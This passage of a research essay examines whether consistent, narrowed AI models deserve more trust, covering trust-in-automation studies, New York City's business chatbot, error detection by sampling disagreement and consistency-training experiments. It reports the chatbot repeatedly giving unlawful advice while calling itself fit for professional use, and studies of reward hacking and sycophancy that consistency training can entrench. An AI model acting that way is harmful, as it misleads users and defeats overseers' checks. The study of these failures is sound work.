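Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the measure can't support this. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, almost all its error is variance, yet the model is nearly always on target and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. This objection is strong, because the share of error that comes from variance doesn't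 show how large the total error is. Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion. They believe their tasks had well-specified goals, and they expect bias to dominate where developers train a capable model toward the wrong objective.

### Why long reasoning can also look more stable

Yang and colleagues found that accuracy varied less in models trained for long reasoning than in other aligned models. They compared Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long worked solutions, using science and engineering questions from MMLU. They drew 200 answers per question, then repeatedly resampled them and took majority votes. The table shows the standard deviation of the resulting accuracy, in percentage points.

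| Model | Branching factor | Spread with one answer | Spread with a vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 1.31 | 27.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, aligned | 1.28 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek reasoning version, 70B | 1.23 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.35 | 36.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 1.31 | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek reasoning version, 8B | 1.23 | 27.1 | 9.1 |

When the team removed the usual limits on sampling, the smaller reasoning model lost about 10% of its score, half as much as the aligned Llama of the same size. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long chain of reasoning, which delays the answer until later in the text, where the branching factor is lower. But the reasoning models already had a lower branching factor at the earliest positions, so their training probably accounts for some of the difference.

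These results are compatible with the rising variance share because Yang and colleagues measured token choices and the spread of accuracy, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the error on each question came from variance. Suppose reasoning cuts a model's error from 0.30 to 0.08, with squared bias falling from 0.24 to 0.04 and variance from 0.06 to 0.04. The model has become more stable, but the variance share has risen from 20% to 50%.

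Yang and colleagues compared different models on the same questions, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared one model's shorter and longer runs, or its answers to easier and harder questions. So a reasoning model can be steadier overall than an ordinary one and still be least steady when it reasons longest.

Token choices can be narrow even when runs disagree about the answer. Yang and colleagues cut off the smaller reasoning model's answers after the 25th or the 200th token and had it continue from there. Accuracy fell substantially, and more sharply at the later point, which they interpret as evidence that the model had committed to one line of reasoning. Two runs that commit to different lines early on could each be highly predictable from token to token and still reach different results. Neither team measured the branching factor and the variance share on the same runs, so this explanation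 is untested. If it is right, a developer who monitors token probabilities late in a run will see high probabilities and will discover the disagreement only by comparing the results of separate runs.

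## Trusting a model that repeats itself

Developers can compare separate runs of a model to look for disagreements, but most users can't, and many judge a model partly by whether it answers the same way when they ask again. Supporters of narrowing therefore expect consistent answers to earn trust. The idea that trust grows out of consistent behaviour predates language models. Psychologists developed it by studying couples, and engineers then tested it on industrial machinery, where it held up only in part.

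### From couples to machines

In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust into predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability is how steadily a partner behaves. Dependability is a belief about the partner's character, and faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring in situations that haven't come up yet. The questionnaire, which the psychology website PsyToolkit reproduces, has 17 statements, including five on predictability, such as "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner." They thought that trust develops in stages, starting with predictability and ending with faith.

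The evidence for this was thin. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel later called the 1985 study seriously under-powered, with too few participants to support firm conclusions. Its data also linked faith, rather than predictability, most strongly to love and happiness.

Rempel has since changed his account of trust. He still treats trust as confidence about what will happen, but he points out that people can be just as confident of a bad outcome, as when someone is sure an enemy will harm them. He calls this distrust, and he reserves "low trust" for not knowing what to expect. Repetition can make a user more certain of a model's next answer, but the user needs some other reason to think it will be good.

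In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines starts with predictability and ends with faith. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, reports that Muir's later experiments with Neville Moray found the opposite order. People operating a simulated pasteurisation plant started with faith, because they had read what the automatic controls were for but had no record of how they performed. Predictability became important last. The review concludes that trust develops in no fixed sequence and that people use whatever information they have.

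Predictability still affected trust in these experiments. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered operators' trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. Operators could learn to correct for the constant error, so their reaction was reasonable. But it also means that operators can trust the less accurate of two machines more.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They treat trustworthiness as a property of the machine and equate it with what the machine can actually do. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) add that users act on the trustworthiness they perceive, which may differ from the machine's actual trustworthiness.

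A user's trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's ability. (The Princeton study instead measured the calibration of an agent's own confidence.) People stop using a machine they trust too little, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers, and stop checking one they trust too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

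A user's trust can also match a model's average accuracy but not its accuracy on particular topics. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of tax questions correctly but only 60% of housing questions, and a user asks equal numbers of each. If the user expects about 78% of all its answers to be right, they are correct overall but will check too many tax answers and too few housing answers. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity, because the user trusts the system as a whole without distinguishing between its parts.

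How much a user should trust a repeated answer depends on how the model makes mistakes. Suppose a user gets the same answer five times in a row from Model A or Model B in the earlier comparison, each of which is right 90% of the time. If the model is B, whose errors are random, the chance that the answer is right rises from 90% to more than 99.99%, even if all of B's wrong answers to the question would match. If the model is A, whose errors are fixed, the chance stays at 90%. A user who doesn't know which kind of model it is can't tell how much the repetition should increase their trust. Five matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness the more narrowly a model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong.

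Lee and See note that people monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing even if it occasionally fails. In several experiments, people who had other work to do missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only job was to watch it caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with experienced pilots and rare faults. These studies concerned instruments and controls, so they can't show how closely people check a chatbot's prose. But a user who has seen the same answer many times has a similar reason to stop checking.

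### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues sent to the US government, cites it as an example of inconsistency. According to their footnote, ten journalists asked the chatbot the same question and received different, incorrect answers.

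The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that ten of the outlet's staff asked the chatbot whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, and it told all ten that landlords did not. The answer was wrong, because the city bars landlords from rejecting tenants over their source of income, with a minor exception for some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The ten answers agreed with each other but differed from the correct one that a Markup reporter had received at another time. Quartz also got a correct answer when it asked a similar question about tenants on rental assistance.

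The case is therefore better evidence about repeated errors than about scattered ones. If the ten runs were independent and the chatbot was wrong less than 74% of the time, ten wrong answers in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Including the correct answer the reporter received, the chatbot was wrong in ten runs out of eleven. Because the answers came at different times, this is a rough estimate of what a landlord might have experienced. At that rate, someone who asked twice would have had an 83% chance of getting the same wrong answer both times and a 17% chance of getting contradictory answers. Someone who asked three times and believed the majority would have been wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 91% for someone who asked once.

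The journalists recognised the error by comparing the answers with the law. The full story, republished by HackerNoon as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), describes other people doing the same. Rosalind Black, a housing director at a legal aid organisation, tested the chatbot and found that it also said landlords could lock out tenants and charge any rent they liked. The head of a restaurant association had heard about inaccuracies from a business owner. The one correct answer on vouchers may have prompted the ten-person test, though The Markup doesn't say so. If the chatbot had given the wrong answer every time, Black could still have spotted the error, but a landlord who didn't know the law would have lost the only clue the chatbot itself gave, which was that its answers varied.

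Like the operators of the simulated plant, new visitors had reason to trust the chatbot before they had seen how well it worked, because they could read what it was for. The city's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note saying that it might occasionally produce incorrect content. THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom that worked with The Markup, obtained a recording of a March 2024 panel at which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said that the chatbot had "garnered trust". He also said that an error like the one made by Air Canada's chatbot "can't happen to government". The city's chatbot was already giving false legal information by then.

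The chatbot's answers became less stable after the story appeared. A tenant lawyer posted a screenshot in which it gave a flat "no" when he asked whether tenants could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs. When reporters from the two newsrooms entered the same wording twice, both answers differed drastically from his. They suspected that the city was changing the system. From outside, they couldn't distinguish an update from ordinary variation between runs, so they could infer little from the changed answers about whether the chatbot was improving.

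The city also added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the new mayor's transition team saw the earlier coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

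### Whether people can foresee the answers

A landlord who has asked a model about vouchers will probably ask about something else next. The landlord then has to judge from the old answers whether to rely on the new one. The model's consistency on the old questions helps only if its success on them reliably predicts its success on the new one.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of people using a right or wrong answer to one question to judge how the same respondent would do on another. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large test collections. People generalised in ways that software could learn to predict, but the models' successes didn't follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could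 do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people would choose to give them, because their successes encouraged people to use them where they still failed.

In the same year, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But even among easy questions, there was no range where the larger, more heavily trained models made no mistakes or where people reliably caught them. Earlier models had often avoided answering, while the later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

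The Nature study also found that larger models with more training gave steadier results when the same question was worded differently, though some unstable areas remained. Both studies show that a model can become more capable, and more stable under rewording, while still failing where people don't expect it to. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates don't describe current systems.

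### Learning a model's fixed faults

The best argument for a model that repeats itself is that people can learn its faults. Lee and See report that a lasting fault lowers operators' trust only until they understand it and can work around it. People who know about a fault in advance will still rely on the faulty machine. They can also limit their distrust to the part that fails. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Princeton University researchers also find that, in nuclear risk assessment, a system that fails in known ways is often preferable to one that fails less often but unpredictably.

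A business owner who knew which subjects a chatbot always got wrong could likewise take those questions to a lawyer, but they need feedback to learn which subjects those are. A plant operator can see the effect of a bad setting on the instruments, but a landlord who turns away a tenant with a voucher may never hear that this was illegal. Suppose that one question in ten triggers the fault and the landlord finds out about only one in 20 of the wrong answers. The first correction would then come after about 200 questions, on average.

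A user who learns that a model is wrong about one thing still has to work out what else it gets wrong. Someone who found out that New York's chatbot was wrong about housing vouchers might sensibly have ignored everything it said about housing. But The Markup found that it also wrongly told businesses that they could refuse cash, take workers' tips and conceal funeral prices. A business owner who distrusted only its housing advice could still have followed those answers.

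An update can then make what users have learned out of date. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia, meaning that when a machine's performance changes, people's trust adjusts gradually, with the largest shift at the start. Users who had learned an old version's faults could keep avoiding tasks that the new version handles well and keep relying on it for tasks it now does worse.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They recommend showing users how a system has performed and how its performance depends on the situation. For the New York chatbot, this could have meant publishing test results by subject, so a landlord would know its answers on housing were often wrong. The city instead told visitors to double-check everything. That was sound advice, but it gave them no way to tell which answers most needed checking.

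## When every run gives the same wrong answer

A user who can't check every answer could still rely on a narrowed model if nearly everything it repeats is acceptable. There is some reason to hope for this, because many wrong answers are unstable. Hägele and colleagues found that models changed their answers to a large share of GPQA's science questions when sampled again or given different worked examples in the prompt. Training that steadies a model might remove errors that come and go between runs, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

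### Errors that change with the wording

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, argue that a model hallucinates when prompts with the same meaning activate different internal pathways and lead to different answers. "Hallucination" usually means any false statement that a model presents as fact, but they use the word only for answers that change when someone rewords the question. They class a stable false answer as bias or missing knowledge. Their title is therefore true by definition, but the claim that cutting variance makes a model more reliable is worth testing.

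They tested it by shrinking a very small open model, Qwen3-0.6B. In several stages, they removed some of its parameters and retrained the rest to match the probabilities of a larger-capacity model. To measure stability, they wrote paraphrases of each prompt, collected the model's answer to each at temperature zero, and took the share of answers that matched the most common one. This is a measure of invariance to wording. The original model scored 23.8%. With about a third of its parameters gone, it scored 55.9%. (Flouro and Chadwick developed the method at a company, SparseTech, and list it as patent pending.)

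Flouro and Chadwick acknowledge that a drop in variance reduces total error only if it exceeds any rise in squared bias. A second test used 50 arithmetic problems and 50 factual questions, with ten paraphrases of each. The shrunken model was barely more stable than the original on arithmetic (0.32, up from 0.30) and much less stable on factual questions (0.23, down from 0.44). It also settled on some wrong answers. When asked for the largest planet, the original model's answers varied between Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, while the shrunken model answered "the sun" to six of the ten paraphrases. Flouro and Chadwick warn developers never to optimise stability without also measuring accuracy, and their stability scores don't measure how many answers were right.

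The planet example shows what can happen when training pushes a model toward a single answer. Unless the training also changes which answer is most likely, the model stops making errors on questions where the right answer was already the most likely one and gives a wrong answer every time on the others. The overall effect on accuracy depends on how many questions of each kind the model gets.

### How often consistent agents are right

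On many tasks, the most common answer is the right one. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The agent could search a set of ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant, open one by its title, and submit an answer. Four models attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

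Mehta counted the different sequences of actions each model took over its ten runs of a question. In the table, a question counts as consistent for a model if the model took at most two different sequences, and inconsistent if it took four or more.

| Model | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy on inconsistent questions | Questions handled consistently but answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
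| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% |

Much of the gap in accuracy comes from difficulty, since easy questions tend to produce both consistent behaviour and right answers. On the 132 questions that the four models got right at least 80% of the time on average, the gap shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. A separate analysis that adjusted for difficulty still found a link between consistency and accuracy in every model except Claude. Mehta attributes this exception to Claude having too few failures for a link to show. The difficulty scores come from the same runs as the accuracy figures, so no such adjustment can cleanly separate the two.

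Consistency was much less reassuring on the 36 hardest questions, where the models averaged below 40% accuracy. In 61 cases a model handled one of these questions consistently, but automatic scoring marked its majority answer wrong in 52 of them. A single annotator judged that about 30% of the 52 were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". In the other 36 or so, about three in five of the 61 consistent cases, the model kept giving a wrong answer.

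The failure rate is high partly because Mehta identified the hard questions by their low scores. With more lenient scoring, consistent cases still did 9 to 16 points better than inconsistent ones on the same questions. So consistency was still a good sign, but on hard questions it was not enough to make the answer probably right. Inconsistency also had an advantage on these questions, because in 27 of the 69 inconsistent cases at least one of the ten runs produced the right answer.

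### Why steady models repeat their errors

Claude was the most accurate and the steadiest of the four models, averaging 2.3 different action sequences per question. Its errors were also the most repetitive. Of the questions where its majority answer was wrong, it was consistent on 61%, compared with 25% for Llama, which averaged 4.2 sequences. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if improvements first remove the errors that vary between runs.

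Mehta attributes the repetition to the way each of an agent's steps builds on the earlier ones. A poorly chosen first search, for example, determines what the agent reads next. If the model takes the same wrong first step in every run, all the runs will reach the same wrong answer.

Programming agents can go wrong in the same way by misreading the task. Suppose a bug report says that a program silently converts some data, and the agent reads this as a request to warn users. Each run might produce tidy, working code that leaves the bug in place. In a smaller study, with ten repair tasks from SWE-bench and five runs of each task per model, Mehta found that 71% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures came from making the same wrong assumption on every run. Claude was again the most accurate model, succeeding in 58% of its 50 runs. About 15 of its 21 failures therefore came from repeated assumptions,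 and those 15 could come from just three tasks.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied a different kind of consistency that matters when developers let a model check its own work. They tested ten leading models on 491 concepts to measure whether each model applies a concept the same way when it writes an answer and when it later evaluates that answer. In a clinical setting, with mistakes that physicians had validated, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. One possible explanation is that a model that consistently misunderstands a concept will approve its own errors. A comparison of ten models can't confirm this, because the models differ in many other ways.

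A repeated error also reaches everyone who asks the same question. If 1,000 people ask Model B from the earlier comparison the same question, about 100 get a wrong answer, whereas with Model A either none or all of them do. If all 1,000 are wrong, they would find no disagreement by comparing their answers, and a second model trained on similar data might make the same mistake.

### How disagreement reveals an error

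When errors do vary, software can use the variation as a warning without knowing the right answer. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the samples spread across the groups. A common measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy of the groups' shares of the samples. If ten samples split into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten fall into one group, it is zero. The software then flags the questions with the highest scores or withholds their answers.

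Disagreement between runs can warn that an answer is wrong, but narrowing can remove this warning without changing a model's accuracy. Suppose each question in a set has two possible answers, and the model is right in 90% of runs on 80% of the questions and in 40% of runs on the rest. Further training then makes it always give the answer it previously gave more often. Its accuracy is still 80%, but it now gives the same wrong answer in every run on the remaining 20% of questions.

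| | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that two runs disagree, where the right answer leads | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that two runs disagree, where the wrong answer leads | 48% | 0% |
| Share of questions on which two runs agree | 76% | 100% |
| Accuracy when two runs agree | 89.5% | 80% |

After narrowing, the two-run check that caught most of Model B's errors would catch none.

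Mehta tried this kind of filter on the HotpotQA agents. The next table compares using a single run, taking a majority vote over three runs, and answering only if all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
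| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting barely helped, as with Model A's fixed errors. Mehta contrasts this with earlier results on single answers, where voting had added 5 to 17 points. Withholding answers when the runs disagreed worked much better for three of the models, although it tripled the cost and left about 40% or more of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, answers from unanimous runs were hardly more accurate than those from single runs. Yet Gemini had shown the largest gap when Mehta counted sequences of actions, so a developer would have to find out which kind of agreement is informative for each model.

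For the three models that Mehta tested both ways, disagreement also predicted failure better than the model's own confidence rating. On 100 questions, when a random failure was paired with a random success, measures of disagreement gave the failure the higher warning score 65% to 74% of the time. Confidence ratings did so 48% to 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. Across all 200 questions, the figure for disagreement was lowest for Claude, the steadiest model, at 62%, and highest for Gemini, at 78%.

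### When all the samples agree

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often an aligned model's answers vary too little for this kind of detector to work. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who ran compressed versions of small and medium-sized models on one desktop-class chip. The main test sampled ten answers, at a temperature of 1, to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers subjects where misconceptions are common.

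On 40% of the 790 questions, all ten samples fell into a single group. Semantic entropy is zero for each of these questions whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Detection on these questions would therefore be at chance for any model, which is 0.500 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The empirical finding is how often the samples all fell into one group. Over all 790 questions, the same detector scored only 0.548.

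Token entropy still gave a weak signal on the single-group questions, scoring 0.603. It averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities while the model writes one answer, so it can detect uncertainty over individual words even when every sample makes the same claim. The signal reversed in some subjects, where the model was more certain when it was wrong. Another small language model labelled the answers as right or wrong, and its labels agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers.

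Token entropy did better on arithmetic word problems, at 0.724. When Liu kept only the lowest-entropy half of the answers, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. But filtering by answer length alone raised it to 96.0%, because the model tended to write more on problems that were hard for it.

The 40% depends heavily on how Liu decided that two answers mean the same. The main method groups two answers together if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters, a rough stand-in for meaning. A method that compares numerical representations of meaning found a single group of answers for 79% of the questions. On a subset of 200 questions, letter pairs gave 28.5%, while models trained to judge whether one statement implies another gave only 6% to 9%. Liu thinks those models separate answers that differ only in supporting details, but the range of results leaves the true rate very uncertain.

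Two other results are reasons for caution. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens in the main setting, but in a test on 50 questions, the single-group rate fell from 32% at that length to 8% at 200 tokens. Longer answers contain more details that can differ. Raising the merging threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 should also lower the rate, since it makes the similarity requirement stricter, yet the reported rate rises from 28% to 55%. Either the description of the method or the calculation appears to contain a mistake.

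Liu also compared aligned models with their base models on the 200-question subset, using letter pairs throughout. This comparison is more informative than the 40% figure because it uses the same measure for both groups of models.

| Base model and its aligned version | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not available | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B and Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
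| Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Alignment training made complete agreement far more common in Qwen3 but had almost no such effect in Tülu 3, whose training combined DPO on a varied set of preferences with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Complete agreement also stayed at 1.0% in an aligned version of Mistral other than Zephyr. The loss of disagreement therefore depends on the training recipe, and a developer who wants to use a sampling-based detector has to measure it for each model. Liu attributes the collapse in Zephyr to DPO. However, the average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 8.6 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 8.0 during DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally to the narrowing.

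These comparisons don't show that disagreement among a base model's samples would have revealed its errors. The base version of Qwen3 produced an average of 9.3 groups from ten samples. If nearly every sample disagrees with every other, entropy is close to its maximum whether the model is right or wrong, so it ranks questions little better than if it were always zero. Detecting errors this way requires a model whose answers vary mainly on the questions it gets wrong.

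Comparing answers with an outside source works even when the samples all agree. Liu used a small model to test whether answers matched TruthfulQA's reference answers. This method scored 0.582 overall and 0.678 in the subjects where token entropy had failed. Real questions don't come with reference answers, so a practical version would have to look up independent documents and might do worse.

### Training a model to agree with itself

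Alignment training often makes a model's outputs more consistent with each other as a side effect, but developers can also train for consistency directly. Consistency training teaches a model to behave alike across related prompts or different ways of sampling. It usually takes its targets from the model's own outputs, which saves people the work of writing correct answers.

In 2025 Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The method uses pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and the other adds the user's suggestion that the answer is 14. Training pushes the model to treat the second prompt as it treats the first. An earlier version of the method matches the text of the two answers, while the version Irpan and colleagues introduced matches the model's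 internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each prompt.

This improves the model only if its response to the plain prompt is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, point out that Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary aligned models, which usually answer plain prompts without sycophancy, so the training reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, instead fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults, and then applied seven methods of consistency training in 602 runs.

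The table shows how often the fault became less common across all the methods. Its last two columns give the average change in the fault's frequency, in percentage points, for the two methods that use pairs of prompts.

| Fault | What the faulty model does | Runs in which the fault fell | Matching text | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its work is scored | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
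| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves broadly after narrow training, for example on risky financial advice | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | Rates restaurant reviews by misleading cues, such as a mention of "ambiance" | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong arithmetic | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training nearly always reduced reward hacking but usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani argue that this happens because the training weakens behaviour that varies and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of approval and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms, from guessing test cases to repeating identical questions to raise a count. To measure this difference roughly, Africa and Mani compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced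 for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than testing one model under changing conditions.

The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. It made sycophancy 19.8 points more common on average in Llama 3.1 models without alignment training, but the average change was −0.2 points in versions that had been through alignment training before the researchers added the fault. Alignment training therefore protected substantially against this fault but had little effect on the other three.

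Several of the methods generate a few candidate answers, score them, for example by the model's own confidence, and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that this selection amplifies a fault if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and suppresses it if they are less often faulty. Suppose half of a model's answers are faulty and the faulty ones always score higher. The highest-scoring of three candidates is then sound only if all three are sound, so the share of faulty training answers rises from 50% to 87.5%. If the faulty ones always score lower, it drops to 12.5%.

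In the experiments, though, scores and faults were only weakly related. In most cases the share of faulty answers varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores. To find out how much selection mattered, Africa and Mani trained some models on one of their own answers to each prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking still fell, by 7 points on average, and sycophancy hardly changed. They infer that training on self-generated text is enough to weaken unstable faults, but that sycophancy grows because of scoring and selection. Their explanation of sycophancy fits awkwardly with the weak link between scores and faults, and they acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal account.

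Consistency training could also reduce one fault while increasing another. Before the training, the faulty models almost never helped with the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and their average score for harmful help was 0.003. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only reward hacking would have seen an improvement in many of these models.

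Africa and Mani induced all four faults artificially, and language models judged many of the results, so the size of the effects in deployed systems is unknown. The largest models showed a different pattern, with reward hacking increasing, but they had only one run per condition because of the computing required. Africa and Mani advise developers to remove stable faults such as sycophancy before any consistency training, and to repeat their safety tests afterwards on a model of the size they plan to deploy.

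## Stable on familiar inputs, untested on others

Even thorough safety tests cover only the prompts a developer thought to include. Once a model is in use, people phrase requests in new ways, raise new subjects and connect the model to new tools. A difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers trained and tested it on is called a distribution shift. The argument that narrowing makes a model safer depends on its behaviour staying steady through such shifts, and developers can't tell from a repeatability score whether it will.

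### One prompt or several

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The chance that two runs of the same prompt give the same answer is

R(x) = Σ p(y|x)²

and the chance that a run of x gives the same answer as a run of a second prompt, x′, is

M(x, x′) = Σ p(y|x) · p(y|x′)

R(x) is the chance that two runs of prompt x give the same answer, and M is the chance that a run of x matches a run of x′. M can't be larger than √(R(x) · R(x′)), so answers that vary widely within each prompt can't match often across prompts. But M can be zero even if each prompt gives the same answer every time. If a refund agent approves a request 99% of the time in one wording and refuses it 99% of the time in another, two runs of the same wording agree 98% of the time, while runs of different wordings agree only 2% of the time.

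A model can also be invariant without being repeatable. For example, a story-writing tool might pick evenly among ten plots, however the user words the request. Both R and M are then 10%, because the wording doesn't affect the probabilities. A tester who wants to know whether wording matters should therefore compare M with R. If M is much lower, the wording has changed the answers. In the Princeton study, rewording reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by a fifth, and repeating the original prompts would not have revealed that loss.

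Some changes to a prompt should change the answer. If the policy allows refunds only on flexible tickets, the agent should decide differently when the ticket type changes. Repeatability can be tested by running the same prompt again, but testing for invariance requires judging which details matter.

### A boundary that repeated tests can miss

A model is brittle if a small or irrelevant change in the input causes a large change in its behaviour. A simple curve shows how narrowing could hide this from a tester:

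failure rate = 1/(1 + exp(−kd))

Here d is the distance past a boundary, such as the point where a request becomes too unusual for the model to handle correctly. It is negative before the boundary. The number k sets how abruptly the model begins to fail. The table compares a model that fails gradually (k = 2) with one that fails abruptly (k = 20). The figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Position of the input | Gradual model fails | Sharp model fails |
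|---|---|---|
| Half a unit before the boundary | 27% | 0.005% |
| A tenth of a unit before | 45% | 12% |
| At the boundary | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth of a unit past | 55% | 88% |
| Half a unit past | 73% | 99.995% |

If a developer runs an input half a unit before the boundary 20 times, the gradual model has a 99.8% chance of failing at least once, while the sharp model has less than a one in 1,000 chance. The developer would need to run that input about 66,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the sharp model fail. With an input a tenth of a unit before the boundary, 20 runs would give a 92% chance.

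Reward training can in principle produce this kind of sharpening. Suppose a right and a wrong answer are equally likely in the starting model, and the wrong answer's reward minus the right answer's is c·d, so the wrong answer starts to score higher at the boundary. The formula for the optimum then gives the wrong answer odds of exp(cd/β). Converting these odds into a probability gives the failure curve above, with k = c/β. If c = 1, a penalty of β = 0.5 gives the gradual model and β = 0.05 gives the sharp one. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect on a choice between two answers, because sampling at temperature T divides the log odds by T. A temperature of 0.1 would turn the gradual model into the sharp one.

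This derivation assumes that the formula holds for inputs outside the training data, but a real network may extrapolate differently. Training can also move the boundary, and if the boundary moves far enough away, the sharper model will handle many inputs that used to cause failures.

Even with the boundary fixed, the sharp model can be the better choice. Suppose 99% of requests fall half a unit before the boundary and 1% fall half a unit past it. The gradual model fails 27.4% of the time overall and the sharp model 1.0%. But a test on familiar requests alone would give almost exactly the gradual model's overall failure rate, while the sharp model would fail about 220 times as often in use as in the test. A developer who relied on the test result to decide how closely to supervise the sharp model would supervise it far too little.

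### What unexpected context does to a narrow model

An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some evidence of how narrowed models respond to unfamiliar text. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of context, which the model would normally have written itself, with random tokens, and compared the branching factor with that of an ordinary run at the same position. The branching factor jumped where the random text ended and generally fell again as the model continued. This happened in both base and aligned models, though it fell faster in the aligned ones. In one aligned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the branching factor stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4, a range so small that sampling noise could have distorted the curve.

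Random tokens are an extreme case, but some ordinary instructions had a similar effect. When a task required models to avoid certain words, banning more words could raise the branching factor, even though it left fewer permitted outputs. Yang and colleagues suggest that models process negated instructions poorly.

When the same team tested how agents respond to feedback, bad news sometimes barely raised the branching factor of the most heavily aligned models. In one scenario, a robot is carrying a fragile package down a corridor when the model receives feedback that a cart is blocking the way.

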